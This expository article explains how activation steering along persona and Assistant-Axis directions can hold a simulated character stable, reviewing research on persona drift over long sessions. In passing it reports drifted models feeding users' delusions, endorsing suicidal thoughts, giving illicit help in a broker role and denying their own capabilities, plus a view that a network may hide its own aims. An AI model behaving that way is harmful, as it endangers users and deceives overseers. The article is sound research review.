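# Activation steering along persona directions to hold a simulated character stable

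## What a simulated character is and what steering does to it

Activation steering along persona directions is a technique for keeping a language model in character. People can have a model write as a pirate, a tutor or a named person, but the character tends to slip over a long stretch of text. Researchers have found that some properties of a character, such as its sarcasm or its resemblance to a standard chatbot, correspond to directions in the space of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it writes. Steering changes these activations during generation, without changing the trained network, to move the text back towards the character the model's operators wanted.

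Emulating a real person is a particularly hard case for activation steering. Suppose a team has a model work for eight hours as a specific researcher. In the morning, the model's notes contain the objections she would raise and the small, quick experiments she prefers. By evening, the model is writing balanced summaries that end with an offer of further help, or arguing for someone else's views. The researcher is the *target character*, the one the model should keep simulating throughout the run. Movement away from her, whether in the text or in the model's activations, is *persona drift*.

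In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, lost its character. After a series of automatic check-ins, it stopped answering as Paul, referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user on Discord, where they were already talking. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reconstructed the incident and found no sign that the character had faded gradually. The software included Paul's description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, when a session began, but omitted it whenever the session resumed. The agent stayed in character in all 46 attempts with the description present on every turn, but failed in 37 of 40 sessions without it, including all ten that had gone through only one check-in.

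A user could easily have missed the change. Of 18 agents that returned to normal-looking conversation after a correction, only one still identified itself as Paul when Fraile Navarro asked who was talking, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. He tested one family of models and one piece of agent software, so the rates may not apply to others.

### Why a model can play many characters

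A model can write as Paul, or as a researcher, because developers first train it to predict how many kinds of text continue: novels, news, code, arguments on web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires the network to model the people in and behind it. In their example, a short story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the network has to track what each of them wants and knows. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs a working model of Obama. After this stage, called pre-training, the network can model many characters, real and invented, and none of them is its own.

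In post-training, developers select one character from those the network can simulate. They format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have the network continue the Assistant's side, and adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The *Assistant* is the default character that results. On this account, it is a character in a text, which is a different kind of thing from the network that generates it.

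Some evidence suggests that the Assistant draws on the same internal machinery as the other characters. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues injected internal features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing, which made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters inside three models and compared one of them, Gemma 2 27B, with its own pre-trained version. The main dimensions along which characters differ were nearly the same in both. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, and on a rival view the network pursues aims of its own that the Assistant character conceals. Steering can work on either view, because it requires only that differences between characters correspond to regular differences in the network's activations.

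Interest in *emulated researchers*, models that reason and write as one particular researcher would, comes partly from alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Few people have a record of good judgement about whether an AI system is safe, and each can read only so many results in a day. Many copies of a model that judged as one of them does could review experiments at once. That researcher's colleagues would also have some idea what they were trusting, which is harder with the Assistant, the model's default character. Anthropic, which develops Claude, acknowledges that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is.

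Each step of that argument is open to doubt, and the last can also support the opposite conclusion. If the model slips out of character and nobody notices, readers keep trusting the output as they would trust the character, even though it now reflects a standard chatbot's judgement.

### Activations, directions and projections

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the other two models that Lu and colleagues studied, have 64 and 80 layers respectively. For each token, every layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Each layer takes a running activation, the *residual stream*, as input and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into probabilities for the next token. Much of the difference between a pirate's next word and an economist's therefore passes through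 this sum.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand, so that it could be plotted as a point on graph paper. Activations from Assistant-like answers cluster towards the upper right, and those from theatrical role-play towards the lower left. An arrow of length 1 pointing from the role-play cluster to the Assistant cluster, say (0.8, 0.6), is a *direction*. The *projection* of an activation at (2, 1) onto this direction is their dot product, 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The projection falls as the text becomes more theatrical, so it can serve as a gauge of how Assistant-like the text is.

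*Activation steering* moves the point along the arrow. Adding two units of the direction moves it from (2, 1) to (3.6, 2.2), where the projection is 4.2. The position at right angles to the arrow stays at −0.4. The size of the move, here two units, is the *steering strength*. Later layers compute everything else from the altered sum, so steering meant to change one property can also change others.

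Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, the model replied that Tongyi Lab, part of Alibaba, had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When they steered it further, it gave oracular advice about how to become free. So moderate steering made the role more complete, but stronger steering replaced the economist with a mystic. The steering only pushed the model to be less like the Assistant, and the model made up details such as the birthplace.

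Different points can have the same projection. On the graph paper, (0.8, 2.6) also has a projection of 2.2, although it lies well away from (2, 1). Different characters can have similar projections too. The angel and demon roles are at similar distances from the Assistant on the axis that Lu and colleagues use, yet models in the demon role gave harmful answers more often. These two roles cannot be distinguished by a single projection, and two careful researchers could hardly be distinguished that way either.

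### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Steering competes with two more familiar ways to set a character, and each of the three changes a different thing.

A prompt changes the text that the model reads but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. It takes a few paragraphs of writing, works on any chat model, and can name the researcher and include samples of her work. But after some hours, the description shares the model's input with hundreds of pages of other material or, as in Paul's case, drops out altogether. The other material can weaken the character or help maintain it. When Fraile Navarro removed Paul's description right after a rich conversation in character, the model's next reply was still in character in all 20 sessions.

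Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the character, which then appears in its replies without a prompt describing it. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that fine-tuning on personality data is more robust than prompting and also outperforms steering. His examples are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each have a single manner, refusing in a sarcastic, caring or poetic voice to help someone buy steroids. Keeping up a whole person for a day is harder, and Lambert adds that the core trade-offs of this kind of training are still unknown. Each new character also needs its own data and training run, which makes it awkward to correct a character halfway through a task.

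Steering changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so one set of weights can serve many characters. Operators can adjust the strength of the steering or turn it off between tokens. They can also measure the activations' projection onto the persona direction first and steer only when it has shifted. Lu and colleagues did this with *activation capping*, which moves the projection back to the edge of a set range whenever it falls outside. Anthropic's reason for intervening only when needed is that constantly steering a model towards the Assistant risks hurting its capabilities.

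Steering requires access to the model's internals. Companies can steer their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can steer a model whose weights are public, but a customer who can only exchange text with a model on a company's servers cannot. Lu and colleagues used three public models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and note that none was a frontier model or was trained for extended reasoning.

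If Lambert is right about fine-tuning, the case for steering depends more on control during the run than on strength. The methods can also be combined. Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to play a broker of inside information while capping its activations. The model still took the role, but it refused the unethical requests or answered them with lawful alternatives. For an emulated researcher, a prompt or fine-tuning might similarly supply the person, while steering keeps a few of her properties stable.

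### Two kinds of drift

What counts as drift depends on the target, and a model playing a role usually drifts towards the Assistant. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in dialogues of over 100 rounds. The characters faded and the models returned to their default behaviour. This effect was worse when the user brought tasks, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Research consists almost entirely of tasks, so an emulated researcher would face the condition in which characters faded more. However, the study tested no real people. A living researcher is a less vivid character than a vampire, which could make her fade sooner or just make the fading harder to see.

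When the target is the Assistant, the model drifts the other way, towards other characters. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that coding and writing help kept their three models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI moved them away from it. Some of these conversations ended with a model feeding a user's delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts. Such harm is probably why most published work on steering against drift focuses on drift away from the Assistant.

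The second kind also appears in working sessions, in a milder form. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, eight of them spent on research or manuscript writing, and asked copies of each session unrelated questions at various points. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model might disclaim any preference in a fresh chat but name Python and defend the choice deep in a session. The shift appeared early and did not grow. Its average size depended heavily on the choice of *LLM judge*, the language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric.

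An emulated researcher can drift both toward the Assistant and away from it, sometimes within the same hour. In the broker conversation without capping, ordinary requests for explanations were enough to bring Qwen's activations back into the Assistant's range. In half of the reruns, the model then refused a request for the sort of illicit help it had been giving. Technical questions would make up most of the researcher's day, and they could have the same effect on her. Lu and colleagues also found that a model moves away from the Assistant when users request a specific authorial voice or press it to reflect on its own workings. Someone emulating an alignment researcher would request a specific voice deliberately and could hardly avoid pressing the model to reflect on itself.

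The Assistant Axis, the direction Lu and colleagues draw from the average role-played character to the Assistant, may be a poor measure of whether she stays in character. The "researcher" role lies close to the Assistant end, and unsteered models typically adopt it while still describing themselves as AI. She could therefore turn into a generic researcher, and then into the Assistant, with little change in her position along the axis. Steering towards the Assistant might keep her from becoming a mystic but also make her return to the default sooner.

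Whether steering is useful to her depends on three questions. Does it keep a character other than the Assistant stable for the length of a real task? Can a handful of trait directions represent one person closely enough to define a particular character? And how much does steering reduce the model's capability and *coherence*, meaning fluent, consistent text that does not repeat itself?

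## How directions for traits and characters are found

Researchers used directions to represent meaning well before chatbots existed. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a small network that gives every word a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Lambert connects this arithmetic to later work in which researchers prompted a language model towards and away from a concept such as honesty and compared the activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the comparison to character traits, and several later papers reuse its procedure.

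### From a description to a direction

The procedure produces a *persona vector* from only a trait's name and a short description. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used it to find a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They described altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefiting other people, often to the speaker's own disadvantage, without expecting anything in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.

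Sun and Zhang gave Qwen each dilemma under ten instructions, five encouraging altruism and five discouraging it, which made 500 combinations. (Chen and colleagues put the opposed instructions in the system prompt.) Models don't always follow instructions, so Sun and Zhang had GPT-4.1-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored less. Without this filter, refusals and half-hearted answers would weaken the contrast.

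Next, they ran each remaining answer through the model again and recorded its activations. A single token's activation has a lot to do with that particular word, so they averaged over all the tokens of the answer. The last step is a subtraction, which they did separately at each layer:

persona vector = mean activation of answers with the trait − mean activation of answers without it

Both groups answer the same questions, so much of what the activations contain about topics such as charity or coworkers appears in both means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The procedure yields one vector per layer. Chen and colleagues selected the layer where steering had the strongest effect, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28.

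Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the activations for sarcastic answers average (5, 4) and those for neutral answers average (2, 0). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new answer with the activation (3, 1) then has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This number means little by itself, since even the neutral mean has a projection of 1.2. The sarcastic mean's projection is 6.2, so the new answer lies 28% of the way from neutral to sarcastic along this direction.

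According to Lambert, the same projection, taken at the last token of the prompt before the model has written anything, predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

### What a trait direction tracks

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector on six games from economics. Instructions that encouraged altruism raised both the judge's ratings and the projections onto the vector, so the projections could be used to measure altruism. Adding the vector also changed the model's behavior. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the persona vector to its activations.

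Steering away from altruism was much less effective than steering toward it. Mild steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering made it offer more money again in two of the games. The projections of answers under selfish instructions were also much like those of answers under no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be fairly selfish by default, which would leave little room to push it further, or that altruism and selfishness do not lie on a single line in activation space. If the second explanation is right, a team that wants a less agreeable character might do better to build a direction for bluntness than to subtract the one for agreeableness.

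The description also has to specify whose trait it is. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from cases in which the model expected *other people* to be altruistic. Steering with this vector changed the model's predictions about another player more than steering with the first one did. A loosely worded description of "careful" could produce either a researcher who is careful in her own work or one who assumes that everyone else is careful.

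A more serious problem appeared when Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model, steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's ratings, but the model sent less money. It wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious amount of around $30 as a first step. The same judge had filtered the answers used to build the vector, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge is potentially circular. The vector was at least partly a direction for *sounding* forgiving. The same procedure could produce a "sceptical" direction that makes a model's prose more sceptical without changing which experiments it approves. This result comes from one small model, but I see no step in the procedure that would prevent it in a larger one.

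### A map of 275 roles

To study how whole characters differ, and not just single traits, Lu and colleagues computed a vector for each of 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list and wrote five system prompts for each role. Lu and colleagues used the same 240 questions with every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They chose the questions to bring out differences in character. For example, an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer differently when asked what they think of people who take credit for others' work.

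For each role, an LLM judge sorted the answers into three groups: those in which the model fully became the character, those in which it still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes, and those in which it did not take on the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations in each remaining group that had at least ten answers. Each average is a *role vector*, computed without subtracting the activations for an opposite role. Some roles produced two vectors, such as one for answers in which the model fully became a robot and one for answers in which it did so only partly. Each of the three models had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

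Lu and colleagues used *principal component analysis* to find the main ways in which these vectors differ. The method first subtracts the average of all the role vectors, so that only differences between roles remain. The first component is the direction along which the roles are then most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Only 4 components account for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, describing them would take hundreds of components.

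These small numbers are easy to overinterpret. The analysis starts from simplified data, since averaging over as many as 1,200 answers removes most of what is specific to any one of them. In 18,777 ordinary Assistant replies, Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explained between 19% and 34% of the variance in activations. They attribute the rest to things like content and syntax. The 275 roles are also broad types, such as "researcher". The differences between two researchers may lie in the 30% that the leading components leave out, or may not appear in this set of roles at all.

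The first component is the easiest to interpret, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role aligned with the component in each model. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement fell quickly for later components. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, with a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's second component is different, and its third is nearly unrelated to the third in the other two.

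Lu and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' procedure for 240 traits and analysed the resulting persona vectors in the same way. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The first component ran roughly from conscientious and calm to impulsive and flippant. A list of jobs and creatures and a list of adjectives thus led to a similar main distinction between what developers train an assistant to be and what they train it to avoid.

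### Deriving the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues then located the Assistant on this map by asking the models the same 240 questions, with a neutral system prompt or none, and averaging the activations. The default Assistant was almost at one end of the first component, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the other nine leading components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

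The first component therefore looks like a measure of how Assistant-like a character is, but principal component analysis does not guarantee this. It finds whatever varies most among the roles on the list, and in another model, that might be something else. For this reason, Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* by a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-played role vectors

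Suppose the graph paper has a bard at (1, 0), a ghost at (2, 1) and a reviewer at (6, 5). Their mean is (3, 2). If the default Assistant is at (7, 5), subtracting the mean gives (4, 3), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The Assistant's projection onto this direction is 8.6. The reviewer's is close to that, at 7.8, and the bard's is only 0.8.

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the Assistant Axis and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the agreement is substantial. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are clearly different. Lu and colleagues found that the subtraction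 worked as well as the component for steering, and they recommend the subtraction for other models.

Lu and colleagues used two tests to check whether the axis is a product of post-training. The first compared Gemma with its pre-trained version, whose first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model. The pre-trained version only processed role-play answers that the finished model had written, so this shows that it registers the differences between characters, but not that it would produce those characters by itself.

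In the second test, Lu and colleagues used the axis from the finished versions of Gemma and Llama to steer the pre-trained versions. A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions, so they gave it openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. When they steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. After "I would describe myself as", the models also listed more traits like friendly and kind. The direction thus seems to have represented helpful people first and become associated with being an AI later.

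The same steering also made Llama describe itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded, and made Gemma less outgoing but less anxious. If this carries over to finished models, steering an emulated researcher towards the Assistant could make her less curious.

### What else the subtraction picks up

Subtracting one mean from another captures every average difference between two sets of answers, including differences unrelated to the trait. Suppose the horizontal number on the graph paper tracks how political an answer's subject is, and the vertical number tracks how sarcastic the answer is. If most of the sarcastic examples are about politics, the persona vector (3, 4) has a politics component of 3. A sincere answer about politics at (5, 0) then has a projection of 3.0, which is higher than the 2.6 of the mildly sarcastic answer at (3, 1). Steering with this vector would also bring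 politics into conversations about unrelated subjects.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a concept into a model's answers. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines how well an answer expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. They sorted the training examples into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% from a single group.

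Each concept's vector was its mean activation minus the average over all the concepts. Steering with this vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed topics, a loss of 46%. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so it largely represented that topic.

Their remedy, *contrastive covariance steering*, uses the spread of the activations as well as their means. A real feature of the concept should vary among the examples of that concept more than it does elsewhere, whereas a topic varies in everyone's examples. For each concept, the method computes a matrix:

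A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

Here, S measures how far a concept's activations scatter, in every direction, around the common centre of all the concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise scatter in the other concepts. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target concept scatters most relative to the rest. The method keeps a few of these directions, 32 in one default setting, and removes the part of the steering vector that lies outside their span.

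In the sarcasm example, the two groups have a common centre at (3.5, 2). The sarcastic answers are nearly all political, so suppose their variance is 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. The neutral answers cover many subjects but are about equally sincere, so suppose their variances are 9 and 1. Adding the squared distance of each group's mean from the centre gives a scatter of 3.25 and 9 for the sarcastic answers, and 11.25 and 5 for the neutral ones. If the two numbers vary independently within each group, the cross terms cancel. With r = 1, subtracting the neutral scatter from the sarcastic scatter gives −8 horizontally and +4 vertically, so the method keeps the vertical direction and drops the horizontal one. The sarcastic mean's displacement from the centre changes from (1.5, 2) to (0, 2), which removes politics without requiring a label for it.

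In the planted-topic test, Xenos and colleagues found that the projected vector lost only 12% of its score, ending at 0.543, and had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. This score was close to the 0.583 achieved by removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing the confound in advance. Projection also improved ordinary difference-of-means vectors on AxBench by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models, even without a planted skew, which suggests that ordinary training data already contain many confounds. The advantage lasted through 20-turn conversations, although a short written instruction still beat every form of steering in the single-turn AxBench test.

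The method fails to remove a confound that varies more among the target's examples than among those of the other concepts, because its formula counts that variation as part of the target concept. It also needs a suitable set of other concepts and enough examples of each concept to estimate the scatter. Xenos and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding five to ten other concepts, and did worse with 50 than with 20.

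Confounds would be a particular problem for a direction meant to represent one researcher. Subtracting the average of general text from the average of her papers would capture her subject, the format of the journals she publishes in and probably the length of her paragraphs. Papers by other people on the same problems would make a much better comparison. The Assistant Axis could have a similar weakness. The model's default answers may contain more lists and headings than its answers when playing a ghost, and some of that difference could end up in the axis, even though steering along it clearly changes more than the formatting.

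### Predicting which directions will fail

Some directions work poorly even when computed from carefully matched examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Each behaviour had questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions, then tested on 500 others whether steering made the model favour the answer showing the behaviour more. On average it did, but for about a third of the questions, steering had the opposite effect. That share ranged from 3% for the best combination of behaviour and prompt format to 50% for the worst.

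Braun found two warning signs that show up before any steering. One is disagreement between the individual examples. Each question gives a difference between the two answers' activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If one question gives (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4), the vertical parts cancel and the average is (3, 0). The average has length 3, while each difference has length 5 and a cosine of only 0.6 with the average. In Braun's data, behaviours whose differences had high cosines with their average were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their questions the wrong way. The lengths also reflect this disagreement. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

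The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups of answers. Braun projected the activations of both groups onto the line through their means and computed the *discriminability index*, d′, which is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread around them. In the sarcasm example, the means project to 6.2 and 1.2. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 5 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 5, d′ is 1, and many neutral answers project higher than many sarcastic ones. A fixed push along the line then suits only some of the answers. Across the 36 behaviours, a higher d′ went with larger and more reliable effects.

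More data would not have fixed the weak vectors. For most behaviours, a vector built from about 150 examples already had a cosine above 0.95 with the one built from 500. Braun concludes that the failing behaviours do not correspond to a single straight direction. That may be right, but it is also possible that a good direction exists and the difference of means misses it. Other linear classifiers separated the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for the failing behaviours, but this is weak evidence for either explanation. Braun fitted them to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups.

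Changing the prompts did not help much either. Braun tried seven formats, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities with each other ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector was usually hard to steer with the others. At least in this model, a behaviour apparently has no single steering direction.

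The comparison of formats also shows that agreement among examples doesn't guarantee better steering. When Braun used opposed instructions and recorded the activations just before the answer, the individual differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but these vectors steered no better than the others. The differences probably agree because each one contains the contrast between the two instructions, whatever the question. Persona vectors also come from opposed instructions, so agreement among their examples may be weaker evidence of reliable steering than Braun's main result implies, though averaging over whole answers could reduce the problem. A more direct test is to steer on questions not used to build the vector and count how many answers move the wrong way. For an emulated researcher, this requires questions that the real researcher has answered.

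## How a character drifts during a long run

To follow a character through a conversation, researchers average the activations over the tokens of each reply, project each average onto a direction such as the Assistant Axis, and plot the projections turn by turn. In the graph-paper example, the default Assistant had a projection of 8.6 and the average role-played character 3.6. If the activations in a model's first reply average (6, 4), the projection is 7.2, fairly close to the Assistant's. If those in its tenth reply average (4, 3), the projection has fallen to 5.0, closer to that of the average role-played character. Averaging makes the curve smoother but can also hide a lapse, since one sentence out of character barely changes the mean of a long reply.

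### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues plotted such curves for their simulated coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations. For each kind, they invented five users with short backstories, and the model Kimi K2 wrote 20 conversation topics for each user. This gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. A second model played the user, while the model under study had no system prompt, so it began as the default Assistant. They ran the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one of them led conversations in an unusual way.

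The projections fell slightly during coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. They ended much lower in the other two kinds of conversation. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. Each point on a curve averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so the final points may partly reflect which conversations went on longest. This is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference between topics.

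### Sliding away or answering the latest request

The model's position on the axis is largely predictable from the latest user message, although a falling curve suggests that the model slides a little further from the Assistant with every turn. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, depending on the model, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

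The message predicts the model's position better than its movement from the previous position, which suggests that the current request mostly determines where the model ends up. If each message instead pushed the model from wherever it already was, the message would predict the movement better. A request for a checklist produces an Assistant-like reply, and a demand to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out produces a very different one. The message predicts movement only weakly, which fits this explanation because movement depends on the previous message as much as on the current one, and neighbouring messages in a conversation tend to be alike.

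Much of the drift is therefore the model's response to a user who makes increasingly strange requests. The model's earlier replies may be prompting those requests, in which case the user and the model drift together. The regression also doesn't rule out a separate effect of the conversation's history. A message about grief, for example, indicates that the conversation is therapy-like, and the kind of conversation alone would predict a good part of the model's position.

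In the broker conversation, Qwen's projection fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required it to invent a past, and rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. Requests for explanations eventually brought Qwen back to the Assistant, though this was a single scripted conversation.

Position also correlates with behaviour. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, recorded the position of each reply in Qwen and the other models, and then followed each exchange with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between a first reply's distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end, but further away their rate depended heavily on the role. An emulated researcher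 is supposed to differ from the Assistant, so a low projection need not be a sign of trouble.

### Sessions of thousands of steps

To separate the effect of history from that of the request, researchers have to ask the same question after different histories. Ding and colleagues did this by putting each of their unrelated questions both to a copy of a coding-agent session and to the same model after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard Assistant, and the drift gap was the difference:

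drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83. That session ran to 9,643 agent steps. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on it, nearly all of them at 12 points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models but close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the developer nor extra training in reasoning predicted its size. The gap varies just as much among newer models. In a September 2026 extension, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

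So history matters when the question stays the same, but its effect appears quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25. When Ding and colleagues followed Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Replacing a session with a shuffled or unrelated one made almost no difference, which suggests that the models respond to the kind of material they have read rather than to the events of a particular session.

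Most of these tests gave the model a fixed window of about 30,000 characters of text, which could have hidden any effect that builds up over a whole session. Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with untruncated sessions and again found no growth, though the uncertainty was wide, from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.18.

Long sessions also go through *compaction*, in which the agent's software replaces old material with a shorter version to save space. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03, within the 0.08 that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. However, the average gap in this analysis was only 0.165, so a change of 0.08 would have been about half of it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against compaction fully restoring the Assistant than against it doing so partially.

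The size of the gap is uncertain too. The average for Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, although the judges broadly agreed on which models drifted more. A test without a judge gives firmer evidence that behaviour changed. Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and the typical reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler.

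Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that it makes a model sound less like an assistant. The results are compatible because the first comes from answers to coding questions and the second from answers to personal questions asked after a lot of coding. A model can stay in its usual role while coding and still claim a favourite programming language when asked. The models in Ding and colleagues' tests also kept saying they were AI, so the shift affected their manner and stated preferences more than their explicit identity.

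### Characters that fade from a prompt

Ding and colleagues studied the default Assistant, which training has built into the weights. A character that exists only in the prompt seems to fade more gradually. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to answer in French and one to be joyful about everything. At each round they asked one copy a test question and checked the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less and less within eight rounds. They also began to follow each other's.

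Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from *attention decay*, in which the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread them evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In an attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues note that this shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. However, a method that increased attention to the prompt made the models follow it better, which is some evidence that the decay contributes to drift.

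These models are old, but later work still finds that prompted characters fade. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw this fading in dialogues well below every model's length limit, so the models had not run out of room for the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to give people the responses they favour, may add to the problem.

Confusion about who said what may cause part of the fading. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client with an invented life and a model giving advice. They asked the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine between the embeddings of the old and new answers, so an unchanged answer scores 0. When they labelled every message in the client's copy of the conversation as its own or its partner's,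 instead of using a standard transcript, drift fell in all three models they tested. Human reviewers also no longer found "echoing", in which one speaker gradually takes on the other's language and views. An emulated researcher who reads hours of notes, colleagues' comments and tool output could have the same difficulty, and clear labels take almost no effort to add.

### Where conversations settle

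When models talk to each other for long enough, their conversations often become similar even if they started on different topics. Researchers call the state they reach an *attractor*, by analogy with physics. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and embedded every reply. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic to leave only differences in how the models wrote. Debates between copies of one model began close to those of other models but ended in a region of the embedding space typical of that model. For every model, the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings was at least 1.5 times the spread of its own endings. The same regions appeared when the copies were given no side to argue.

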